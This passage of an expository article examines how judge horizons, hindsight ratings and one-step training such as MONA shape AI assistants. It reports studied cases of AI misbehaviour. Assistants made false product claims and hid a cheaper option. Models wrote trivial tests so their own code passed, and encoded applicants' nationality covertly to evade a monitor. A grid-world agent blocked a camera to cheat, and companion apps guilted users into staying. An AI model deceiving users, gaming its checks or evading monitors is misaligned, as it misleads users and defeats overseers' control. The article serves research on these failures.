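| Hindsight judgments | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a company that measured satisfaction only at the end of the chat would have seen no reason to prefer one assistant over another. For the assistant trained on immediate judgments, a participant's first rating also had no significant correlation with how well the purchase turned out.

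A judge who rates a conversation before its outcome must rely on a forecast, and the assistant's own words shape that forecast. Training can then raise the rating by making the forecast more optimistic. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the outcome without reading the conversation, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. The simulation can be fairly crude. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, true utility still reached 0.12.

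### Why the result does not show impatience

A false claim about a television gives the customer no immediate benefit to trade against a later loss. The customer wants 8K resolution before, during and after the conversation. A customer with present bias would have known that the television lacked it and bought it anyway for some immediate benefit. The human participants also learned something between their two ratings, but hardly any time passed, because the whole study took about five minutes.

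The shop example combines a wrong forecast with a hidden fact. Customers wrongly expect to be happy with a television because they cannot see its specifications. They learn the specifications after buying it, so a later rating can correct the error.

The judge in the shop also read each conversation to its end and still rewarded false claims. Reading a longer transcript does not help if the judge rates it before the consequences appear.

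It is less clear how far these findings apply to current assistants. The models were small and already old, and the researchers trained them intensively on a single task. AI judges supplied all the preferences used in training. These judges agreed with the majority of people in every scenario Liang and colleagues checked, but they checked only ten. The human participants chose among prepared questions, read prepared answers and spent no money of their own.

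The shop is also an easy case for hindsight, because one further fact settles whether the customer did well. Many effects of personal advice build up slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees N further steps, the unseen remainder can distort a comparison by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

As more steps are considered, the bound shrinks quickly if γ, the weight on later rewards, is small and slowly if it is near 1. With γ = 0.9, looking ten further steps ahead can still miss up to 31% of the largest possible difference, while looking fifty further steps ahead misses less than 1%. A simulator would have to forecast all of those steps, including how the user's habits develop. The shop experiment did not test such forecasts.

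### Facts that never come to light

Partial hindsight can miss a failure, as one example from the shop shows. A customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on hindsight judgments named only the $950 model and said it was the only product that met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have no reason to complain after learning that its racks were adjustable. The true utility was 0.81 instead of 1. Nothing in the outcome showed that a cheaper model also met the requirement, so the assistant could mislead the customer without penalty.

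The same difficulty arises whenever a judge sees only part of what an assistant did. An assistant might run a program, get an error message and leave it out of its report. A judge who sees only the report may prefer it to an honest one that mentions the error, and training on that preference rewards the omission. Liang and colleagues cite a 2024 theoretical analysis by Lang and others in which feedback from people who cannot fully observe an assistant's actions can teach it to deceive them. In that analysis the harm occurs within the interaction, even if nobody neglects the future. Waiting a month would not help a judge who still could not see the error message, because the judge needs a fuller record of what the assistant did.

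### Ratings two days apart

In ordinary use, people often find out later whether a reply was any good. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to collect these later judgments. It asked people to rate a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about topics such as homework, shopping and travel. When a related email, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about a trip, later appeared in the person's Gmail account, the extension showed the old conversation and asked for a new rating.

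Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, more than two-thirds of them about homework. Participants rated 71 of the conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

| Quality rated | Times the rating rose | Times the rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

A higher harmfulness rating means that the reply seemed more harmful, so for each of the five qualities, most revisions were unfavorable. Only the change in trust was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.045). With five comparisons, such a result could easily be due to chance. All 29 changes in clarity were in the same direction, but the result was not significant, perhaps because a few participants made most of the changes.

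Interviews suggest why some opinions changed. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, and then discovered a hidden fact, that the policy had been repealed. Another followed an assistant's recipe, needed YouTube to understand it and got less food than expected. That looks like a wrong forecast, although the participant had not rated this conversation through the extension. A third discussed a school project, then consulted several papers and raised their ratings.

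None of these accounts describes impatience, but the questions were unlikely to reveal it. A student can find a solution accurate, relevant and trustworthy both times and still wish they had asked for a hint instead.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the later ratings reflect better judgment, changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious once it is known. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without a reminder of what had happened since. Answering the questions may itself change people's standards. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more aware of how affirming the assistant was and more skeptical of its praise.

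### What a test of impatience would need

Neither experiment isolates present bias in judgments of AI replies, because neither asked people in advance which reply they would want. A suitable test could borrow the design that Augenblick and colleagues used to study choices about work. Students would choose between a solution and a hint for the next day's homework, then choose again when they sat down to do it, and the experimenters would carry out one of the two choices. Both times, the students would receive the same accurate description of each option's consequences. This would keep what they know and expect as constant as possible, so a systematic shift toward the solution on the day would point to present bias.

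The options would have to be fairly close in value, since a student with average present bias would choose the hint both times in the homework example. If many people switched even when the options were far apart, the bias would be stronger than that average. Until someone runs such a test, the case for impatience rests on analogy with choices about work, consumption and phone use.

### Whether AI judges are impatient

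AI judges could reproduce human impatience even though they have no work to put off or free time to enjoy, because they learn from human writing and often from human preferences. Researchers have mostly tested for this by giving models hypothetical choices between money now and money later.

In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted future money more steeply than people do. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, with models' discount rates between an eighth and a third of people's. They used a standard questionnaire that values a sum A after D days at A / (1 + kD), where k is the discount rate. People had a k of about 0.013, so $100 in 30 days was worth about $72 to them today. The models had a k below 0.005, which makes the same $100 worth at least $87.

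A model can be patient about money and still show present bias. In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) estimated β and δ separately for seven models and compared them with survey answers from 53 countries. The models generally had higher values of both than almost every country, which means less present bias and more patience. But several had a δ above 1, as if money were worth more the later it arrived, which casts doubt on whether the formula describes the models at all.

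The models in *EconEvals* (2025) are closer to the position of a judge, because they choose on behalf of a user. In each question the user can have $100 now or a larger sum later, and the researchers work out the annual interest rate that best fits a model's choices.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
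| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Present bias would produce a high discount rate for short delays and a lower one for longer delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview shows this pattern clearly and GPT-5 hardly at all. Even for Gemini, the effect is small in dollars, since a rate of 24.8% means asking for about $2 extra to wait a month for $100. If the five-year rate reflects ordinary discounting, present bias with a β of about 0.99 would explain the rest. The trouble of waiting for a payment would explain it equally well, and Gemini gave this reason in one of the rare trials in which it chose $100 now over $105 in a month.

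Other tests give conflicting results on how consistent these preferences are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens, closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that the fit is better for larger models. This would imply some present bias. But most models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) showed no consistent trade-off between the size of a reward and its delay.

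A developer may care more about whether a model can adopt a time preference on request than about the model's own preference. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be oriented toward the future or toward the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both built for step-by-step reasoning, shifted their choices substantially in the requested direction. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to think of the future.

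Newer models do better on tasks with exact instructions. When *EconEvals* specified the interest rate a user wanted applied, all 15 models tested made the right choice at least 90% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between money in six months and a larger sum in ten years, which would miss the deadline. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Their main test model, the small Qwen3-4B, picked the late payment about half the time, and its choice depended on the order of the options.

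A capable AI judge can therefore apply a time horizon stated in numbers. None of these studies tested whether it gives proper weight to a user's next month when it compares two replies about a friendship. The shop provides more direct evidence about AI judges, and the problem there was forecasting. Llama-3.1-70B had nothing to gain from an immediate reward, yet it preferred the assistant that made false promises when it judged conversations before their outcomes were known.

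## When judging one reply at a time ignores the future, and when it does not

The third premise of the argument is that training passes a judge's neglect of the future on to the assistant. Whether it does depends on two horizons. The judge's horizon is how far ahead they count consequences when choosing between two replies. The training method's horizon is how many turns' scores it adds up when it adjusts the assistant, and the usual form of RLHF counts only one reply's score. An assistant trained this way need not be short-sighted if its judges look far enough ahead.

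### Why one step can be enough

The argument needs a few terms from reinforcement learning:

- The state, s, is the conversation so far, together with anything about the user that affects what happens next.
- The return is the total value of the current turn and all later ones.
- Q*(s, a) is the return to expect if the assistant gives reply a now and the best possible replies from then on.
- V*(s) is the highest Q* that any reply offers in that state.
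- The advantage is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). It is zero for the best reply and negative for any worse one.

Suppose judges always rank replies by Q*, and the assistant always gives the top-ranked reply. On the last turn nothing follows, so the top-ranked reply is simply the most valuable one. On the turn before, Q* is the value of that turn plus the value of the best final reply, which the assistant will in fact give. The top-ranked reply therefore brings the most over the last two turns together. The same reasoning works for the turn before that, and so on back to the first. In symbols, for any way of choosing replies:

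expected return = V*(s₁) + expected sum of A*(s_t, a_t) over all turns

No reply has an advantage above zero, and the top-ranked replies all have an advantage of exactly zero, so no other choice of replies can do better. The training method uses only the judge's score for the current reply, which is enough because the score already includes that reply's future consequences.

This condition is hard to meet because the judge has to forecast the consequences correctly, give them full weight and know the state of the interaction. A judge who sees only the anxious user's latest message can't tell whether it is the first request for reassurance or the tenth. The assistant needs the same information. If it remembers nothing from earlier conversations, it will treat both requests alike, however well its judges rank the replies.

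### The student's homework under both horizons

In the homework example, a full solution is worth 6 immediately, and a hint is worth 2 immediately and 6 later. Suppose the later benefit comes in an exam after the ten evenings, when nobody is rating replies any more. A short-sighted judge gives the exam half weight and scores the hint at 5, while a far-sighted judge scores it at 8.

| | Training counts one reply | Training adds up ten evenings |
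|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted judge | Solution (6 to 5) | Solution (60 to 50) |
| Far-sighted judge | Hint (8 to 6) | Hint (80 to 60) |

Only the judge's horizon affects the result. Adding up ten short-sighted scores just gives a larger short-sighted score.

A longer training horizon does help when the delayed benefit arrives during a turn that someone rates. Suppose each hint made the next few evenings' work easier, raising their ratings by 6 in total, and the judge rated only how each evening went. The hint would score 2 on the first evening and add 6 over the later ones. Training that added up the evenings' ratings would then favor the hint by 8 to 6, although the judge never looked ahead. Reinforcement learning normally works this way, by optimizing the total of rewards that each describe only the present. It can account only for consequences that appear in the ratings, and effects on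 an exam next month or a friendship next year usually don't.

### Counting the future twice

Combining a far-sighted judge with a far-sighted training method can also count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a student asks for an explanation of a proof. The assistant can give a full explanation at once, worth 10, which ends the conversation, or it can stall for two turns and then give a poorer explanation, worth 4. A judge who scores replies by long-run value gives the immediate explanation 10 and each of the three replies in the slow version 4, because each leads to the poorer explanation. One-step training compares 10 with 4 on the first turn, so the assistant learns to explain at once. A method that adds up the scores across turns compares 10 with 12, so the assistant learns to stall. In general, adding up long-run scores counts a benefit that arrives on the k-th turn k times.

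Advantages don't have this problem, because they subtract what was already achievable. The first stalling reply has an advantage of 4 − 10 = −6 and the next two have an advantage of 0, so stalling totals −6, while explaining immediately totals 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) proves that a training method can treat exact advantages as rewards, with any discount factor, and still arrive at the best policy. The extra planning is unnecessary, because picking the reply with the highest advantage gives the same result.

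Real scores are only estimates, however, and comparisons reveal only the differences between them, so all the scores could be too high or too low by the same amount. If the best reply in a typical state scores 0.5 instead of 0, every further turn adds half a point to the total. When Knox and colleagues trained agents on simulated preferences in small grid worlds, an agent that could collect a positive total by repeating a loop tended to avoid finishing its task. If every loop had a negative total, the agent hurried to finish, whether or not finishing was the right choice. A chat assistant trained on sums of such scores might learn to prolong conversations, even though no judge had preferred a longer one.

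People who train agents with praise and criticism can cause the same problem. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that trainers tend to give more positive than negative reward, which creates what they call "positive circuits" when the learner gives later rewards nearly full weight. One-step training avoids these loops. Methods such as MTPO and REFUEL, which train over several turns, must account for how much of the future their scores already include.

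### What people express when they compare

Two theories describe how people choose between two stretches of behavior. Under the partial-return theory, people add up the rewards within each stretch and tend to choose the larger sum. Under the regret theory, they choose the stretch that departs less from the best possible behavior. Regret is the negative sum of the advantages, so it accounts for consequences after the stretch ends.

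Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the difference with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage. The second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

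They tested the theories on 50 people recruited online. Participants learned and played a game in which they drove a delivery van across a grid. Every move had a small cost, reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes, which produced 1,812 usable preferences in total. Guessing would give each actual choice a probability of 50%. The partial-return model typically gave it about 54%, and the regret model about 57% (geometric means, from losses of 0.62 and 0.57). The difference is small, but a second test supports it. Among pairs with the same difference in immediate reward, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more.

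*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests whether instructions can change which theory fits people's preferences. In one experiment, with nine participants in each group, only the wording of the question differed. People asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" gave answers slightly but significantly closer to partial return than people asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly shift answers toward regret, perhaps because answers to the ordinary question were already close to it.

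Explicit training had larger effects. Participants who learned to calculate either partial return or regret followed that measure much more closely in the same game. When they moved to a new game, only the training in partial return still had an effect. Participants trained to calculate regret also reported more trouble focusing, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. A developer can therefore accidentally shorten a judge's horizon with a careless question, and may find it harder to lengthen that horizon by teaching the judge to calculate regret.

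Other experiments suggest that feedback does more than report immediate reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two virtual animal-training experiments in which people used rewards and punishments to comment on an action, rather than as a quantity for the learner to maximize. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that such comments also depend on what the learner usually does. Participants trained a virtual dog that had behaved badly, passably or well in two earlier runs. In the third run, every dog took the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 if passably and −10.8 if well.

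The participants seem to have judged the step against the dog's usual behavior rather than perfection. Similarly, someone used to flattering assistants might praise a slightly franker reply that another person would find too soft. When a judge compares two replies to the same message, this baseline affects both equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But the ranking can still depend on whether the judge expects usual or ideal behavior on later turns.

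All of these experiments used simple games. The participants knew the rules, could see how a route or a dog's walk was likely to end, and got no immediate pleasure from a bad choice. The results show that people look ahead in such conditions, but not that a contractor can foresee how a month of reassurance will affect a stranger, or that a tired student will give next month's exam its full weight.

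In their 2024 paper, Knox and colleagues point out that if judges do look ahead, the reward models behind systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 would have learned an approximate advantage instead of an immediate reward. Training on one reply at a time would then be the right way to use them. The calculations are the same under both interpretations, and any set of preferences between single replies fits both equally well. An outsider who inspected the training code therefore could not tell whether the assistant had learned to ignore the future without also studying the judges.

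### Which later replies the judge expects

Even a patient judge with full information has to assume something about later replies. Suppose the student's problem takes two evenings if the assistant gives a hint on the first, and the hint helps only if the assistant also withholds the solution on the second.

| First evening | Second evening | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Nothing left to do | 6 |
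| Hint | Hint | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Hint | Solution | 2 + 3 = 5 |

A judge who assumes ideal later replies values the hint at 7 and the solution at 6, and so prefers the hint. Another judge, who knows that the assistant usually gives in on the second evening, values the hint at only 5 and prefers the solution. Both judges give full weight to later benefits, and both are right about the consequences of the later replies they have in mind.

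Whether the first judge's choice turns out well depends on who judges the second evening. After one hint, another hint is worth 5 and the solution is worth 3, so a far-sighted judge would choose the hint again, and training on both judgments would produce the best plan. But if all of that 5 comes later and the second evening's judge gives it half weight, the judge values the hint at 2.5 and chooses the solution. The student then ends up with 5 in total, less than if the assistant had given the solution at the start.

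The first judge then resembles a naive person, and the second, who expects the actual replies, resembles a sophisticated one. As in the film examples, the second judge's realistic expectations avoid one loss but can cause another. If training is about to improve the second evening's reply, a judgment based on the old assistant's habits will keep the first evening's reply worse than it needs to be. Fresh comparisons after each round of training could correct this, unlike a fixed set of old ones, because judges would by then expect a hint on the second evening.

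Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, build the expected continuation into training. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will go on, so that an optimistic and a pessimistic judge can rank the same two pieces in opposite ways. Their version of regret is:

regret = V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a)

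Here, μ is the policy that actually produces the later steps, and Q^μ is the expected return when it does. Ignoring a penalty for moving away from the starting model, using Q^μ reverses the ranking in the illustration when the assistant usually gives in. The best achievable value is 7, so the hint has a regret of 7 − 5 = 2 and the solution has a regret of 7 − 6 = 1. The definition used by Knox and colleagues assumes ideal later steps, which gives the hint a regret of 0 and the solution a regret of 1.

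Kim and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models with this method and compared them with models trained by DPO, a common technique that learns directly from preferences without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares replies, the larger model's win rate, adjusted for reply length, was 55% with the new method and 33% with DPO. But KTO, a method based on a different theory of human choice, reached 52% and did better than the new method on two other chat tests with the same model.

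These results show that the method can be useful, but they are weak evidence about how people judge. The chat preferences came from AI-generated data, and the mathematics preferences were based on whether an answer was correct. The future in these experiments was also only the rest of a single answer, so nobody had to predict what a user would do next.

### The case for short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider a short training horizon desirable. In *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, they worry about assistants learning multi-step plans that earn high scores in ways their makers would reject. A chat assistant rewarded for a user's ratings over a month could benefit from making that user easier to please, perhaps by gently discouraging them from asking friends for a second opinion. Each reply might look harmless. If later ratings never count toward an earlier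 reply, training gives the assistant no reason to influence future ratings this way.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains the assistant only on the score for the current step, which includes the approver's estimate of how useful that step will be later. The assistant can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the approver in advance. MONA combines a far-sighted judge with one-step training, the lower-left cell of the homework table, and Farquhar and colleagues choose this combination for safety rather than convenience.

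The MONA paper compared its training method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made poor code look good. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

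In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to describe the same finances more favorably for some nationalities than for others, and then used the tone of its summary to decide. The MONA version did not do this, and it reached roughly the best score possible without knowing the nationality.

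The third setting was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Using data released with the original work, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that an agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs. An agent trained with MONA cheated in none and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

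The drawback of this kind of safety is that an assistant trained with MONA won't discover good plans that its approver can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. They also state that MONA can't prevent sycophancy in individual replies. If the approver likes flattery, the assistant will learn to flatter, as it would under ordinary one-step training.

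The approver also has to predict consequences without observing them. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. This conflicts with the hindsight method from the shop experiment. Outcomes can expose a false claim about a television, but rewarding them can also encourage plans that produce good-looking outcomes by unintended means. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to rely on foresight and deal with misleading single replies in other ways.

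Farquhar and colleagues also discuss whose later actions an approver should assume. The safest option is for approvers to ask whether a step would help if they completed the task themselves, but this rules out any plan they could not carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better for approvers to predict how useful the step would be if the assistant continued, without watching what it does. In the two-evening example, an approver who would never give in on the second evening would approve the hint under the first rule, even if the assistant was sure to give in. Under the second rule, the approver would have to predict that the assistant would give in.

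Good foresight may be hard to supply. The original experiment calculated the grid-world agent's approval from a policy already known to behave well. Heath instead used approval that simple statistical models had learned from examples. The best such agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

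## What choices in the moment reveal about what a user wants

Developers train reward models on judges' choices between pairs of replies, treating each choice as evidence of which reply is better. This relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that someone who takes A when they could have had B values A at least as much as B. Companies that run feeds of posts or videos make the same assumption when they take a longer visit as a sign of a happier visitor.

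The assumption holds only if a person's choices are consistent, and present bias makes them inconsistent. The student in the homework example picks the hint when deciding a day ahead but the full solution on the evening itself, so the two choices reveal conflicting preferences. The company behind the assistant mostly sees choices made in the moment, because people open an assistant when they are about to use it. After ten evenings, it has a record of the student choosing the full solution ten times and may conclude in good faith that the student wants solutions.

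### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a company that aims only to please its users but mistakes their choices in the moment for what they want. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been the right response if it had contained salad.

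In their model, a user visits a platform that serves one item after another, such as short videos. An impulsive system reacts only to the latest item and, if that item appeals to it, goes straight on to the next. Otherwise, a planning system decides whether to stay. The planning system also decides whether to visit at all, and it correctly predicts how the impulsive system will behave, much as a sophisticated person predicts their own present bias. The model needs four quantities:

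- v is the average value of an item to the planning system while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the planning system still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive system on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating.

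A visit has two phases. In the first, the planning system wants to be there. This phase lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. The second phase begins once the planning system has had enough. The user now gets nothing from further items and loses W on each, but can leave only when an item fails to attract the impulsive system. This phase lasts p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items on average. Adding the two phases gives:

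expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

When W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, a visit with p = 0 lasts 5 items and is worth 5 to the user. At p = 0.5 it lasts 6 items and is worth 4, at p = 0.8 it lasts 9 items and is worth 1, and at p = 5/6 it lasts 10 items and is worth nothing. If p rises any further, the user quits. A company that kept making its content more moreish would therefore see engagement grow steadily and then suddenly collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest visits are always worth zero to the user.

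Anderson and colleagues' argument about AI assistants left open whether commercial incentives or the training method expl ​ain over-pleasing behavior. The model includes no advertising or subscription targets, so it shows that misreading users can do harm even without commercial incentives. It does not show how much of the harm on real platforms comes from misreading users.

### What session lengths cannot show

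A company that sees longer visits can't tell which change in its content caused them. The table compares three possibilities, all starting from the same numbers. In the first, only p rises. In the second, the more tempting items are also more enjoyable, so v = 2 + 0.8p. In the third, p stays at zero and q rises, because the content holds the planning system's interest longer.

| Average length | Utility if only p rises | Utility if p and v rise together | Utility if only q rises |
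|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.3 | 10 |

Kleinberg and colleagues use the middle case to show that moreishness is not always bad. Up to a length of 6, users stay longer and are better off, but past that point they still stay longer and are worse off. An experiment that tested only the first small step would wrongly suggest that engagement is a reliable guide to whether users are better off.

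Recording the length of every visit, instead of the average, does not solve the problem, because swapping p and q in this model leaves the entire distribution of lengths unchanged. With v = 4, a platform with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives its users a utility of 14 per visit, while one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives them 2.

The length of a visit can mislead even if nobody acts on impulse, because the formula for length does not include v. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, visits of 10 items at v = 1.4 are worth 4, less than visits of 5 items at v = 2. Engagement is a good guide to utility if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value.

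### From feeds to conversations

If we apply the model to an assistant, each turn is an item. The planning system is done when the user has what they came for, and p is the chance that a reply prompts another message anyway. An anxious user who already knows what to do but asks for reassurance again is in the second phase.

The closest evidence for such a phase comes from companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in short chats with popular apps and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app used an emotional tactic to prolong the chat, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a promise of something still to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.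 People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. This supports the idea that people continue after they meant to stop, though staying out of anger is different from giving in to temptation. It is weak evidence about general assistants, whose developers have less reason to make them resist a goodbye.

The model fits conversation less well in other respects. A feed selects from existing items, whereas an assistant writes a new reply for each user. This gives training far more ways to raise p, and also more ways to raise v. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat items as independent draws from a fixed pool, but each reply in a conversation builds on the last. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation,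 in logs from unusually heavy users, but it suggests that p and q can change during a single chat.

Many people also want a conversation with an assistant to be short. If one good answer is worth 6 and settles the matter, the visit lasts one turn and has a utility of 5, the same as the five-item visit above. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign of success. Other developers still count length as a gain. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) reports an experiment on real customers in which a shopping assistant that asked more questions had longer conversations. It measured success by the number of rounds, which can't show whether customers found better products. *Sports Agent* (2026) presents a 36% rise in questions per user as an improvement in a data-analysis assistant. Users might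 have asked more because the answers were good or because the first answer was incomplete. The comparison was also between July and October, so the season could have contributed.

Users of an assistant also say what they want, which viewers of a feed rarely do. This helps only partly, because a request like "solve this for me" is itself a choice made in the moment. Preference training mostly relies on comparisons and ratings rather than session lengths, so the formulas apply directly to companies that optimize engagement. The criticism of revealed preference also applies to ratings, such as a thumbs-up on a reassuring reply.

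### Working backward from choices to goals

An observer could try to correct for present bias when judging what people want from their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would produce a person's behavior. This requires an assumption about how people act on their goals, usually that they choose the best action apart from random slips. An observer who assumes this would conclude that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit simply likes smoking.

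*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also allows for systematic mistakes. Its simulated people walk through a small town to find lunch, and give a benefit d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k is again the discount rate. A naive walker takes the shortest route to the vegetarian café, passes a donut store and goes in. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes takes a longer route that avoids the store. The detour is informative because someone who just wanted a donut would have no reason to make it. The researchers' program uses the observed walks to calculate the probability of each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting, naivety and random error.

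In one test, a person ate at the donut store twice and took the detour to the café once. A program that ignored time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The new program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human participants thought so too. Both figures are close to even, which is reasonable because the person on the detour might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. In another experiment, which asked for explanations of a single walk, both the participants and the program rated false beliefs or ordinary tastes as more plausible than time inconsistency.

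Researchers have since tried the same approach on the data used to train assistants. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) aims to recover the preferences people would express without their biases, including the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. Anyone using such a method has to decide how much of a choice to attribute to bias and how much to the person's goal.

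### Why more of the same data does not help

If L is the later benefit of a hint, the student takes the solution on the evening itself whenever 6 is greater than 2 + βL, that is, whenever βL is less than 4. A student with β = 0.5 and L = 6 and another with β = 1 and L = 3 both have a βL of 3, so both take the solution. Watching them on many evenings, with harder and easier problems, could establish that βL is 3 but not the separate values of β and L. Yet the first student is better served by hints (8 to 6) and the second by solutions (6 to 5). This is an identification problem, because several pairs of goals and biases fit the same choices but the best assistant is different for each student.

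*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves more generally that, in nearly all environments, different sets of goals can produce the same behavior but imply different best plans for someone with consistent preferences. This holds even if an observer has unlimited records of a person's behavior in a known environment and knows exactly how the person discounts the future. Observing the person in several environments might narrow the possibilities. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that picking the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the person's goals.

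Economists face the same difficulty with records of when people finish chores such as tax returns. A rush before the deadline looks like procrastination, but a patient person may also wait in the hope of a less busy day. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that if people become steadily more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, any value of β can explain the pattern, provided the analyst doesn't know how the burden of the chore varies. In their example, people have no present bias (β = 1), but an analyst who assumes the wrong distribution for that burden would estimate β at between 0.56 and 0.82, depending on the assumption. Estimates in that range would normally count as evidence of substantial present bias.

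Under stronger assumptions, choices can reveal both the bias and the goals. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves this for a person who foresees their own bias and faces a fixed end date, using changes in their choices over time. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, also find that the data usually determine the bias in principle. But they warn that precise estimates are hard to get, because the variation their method relies on captures preference reversals poorly. Users who don't foresee their own bias, and whose conversations have no fixed end, are further from these conditions.

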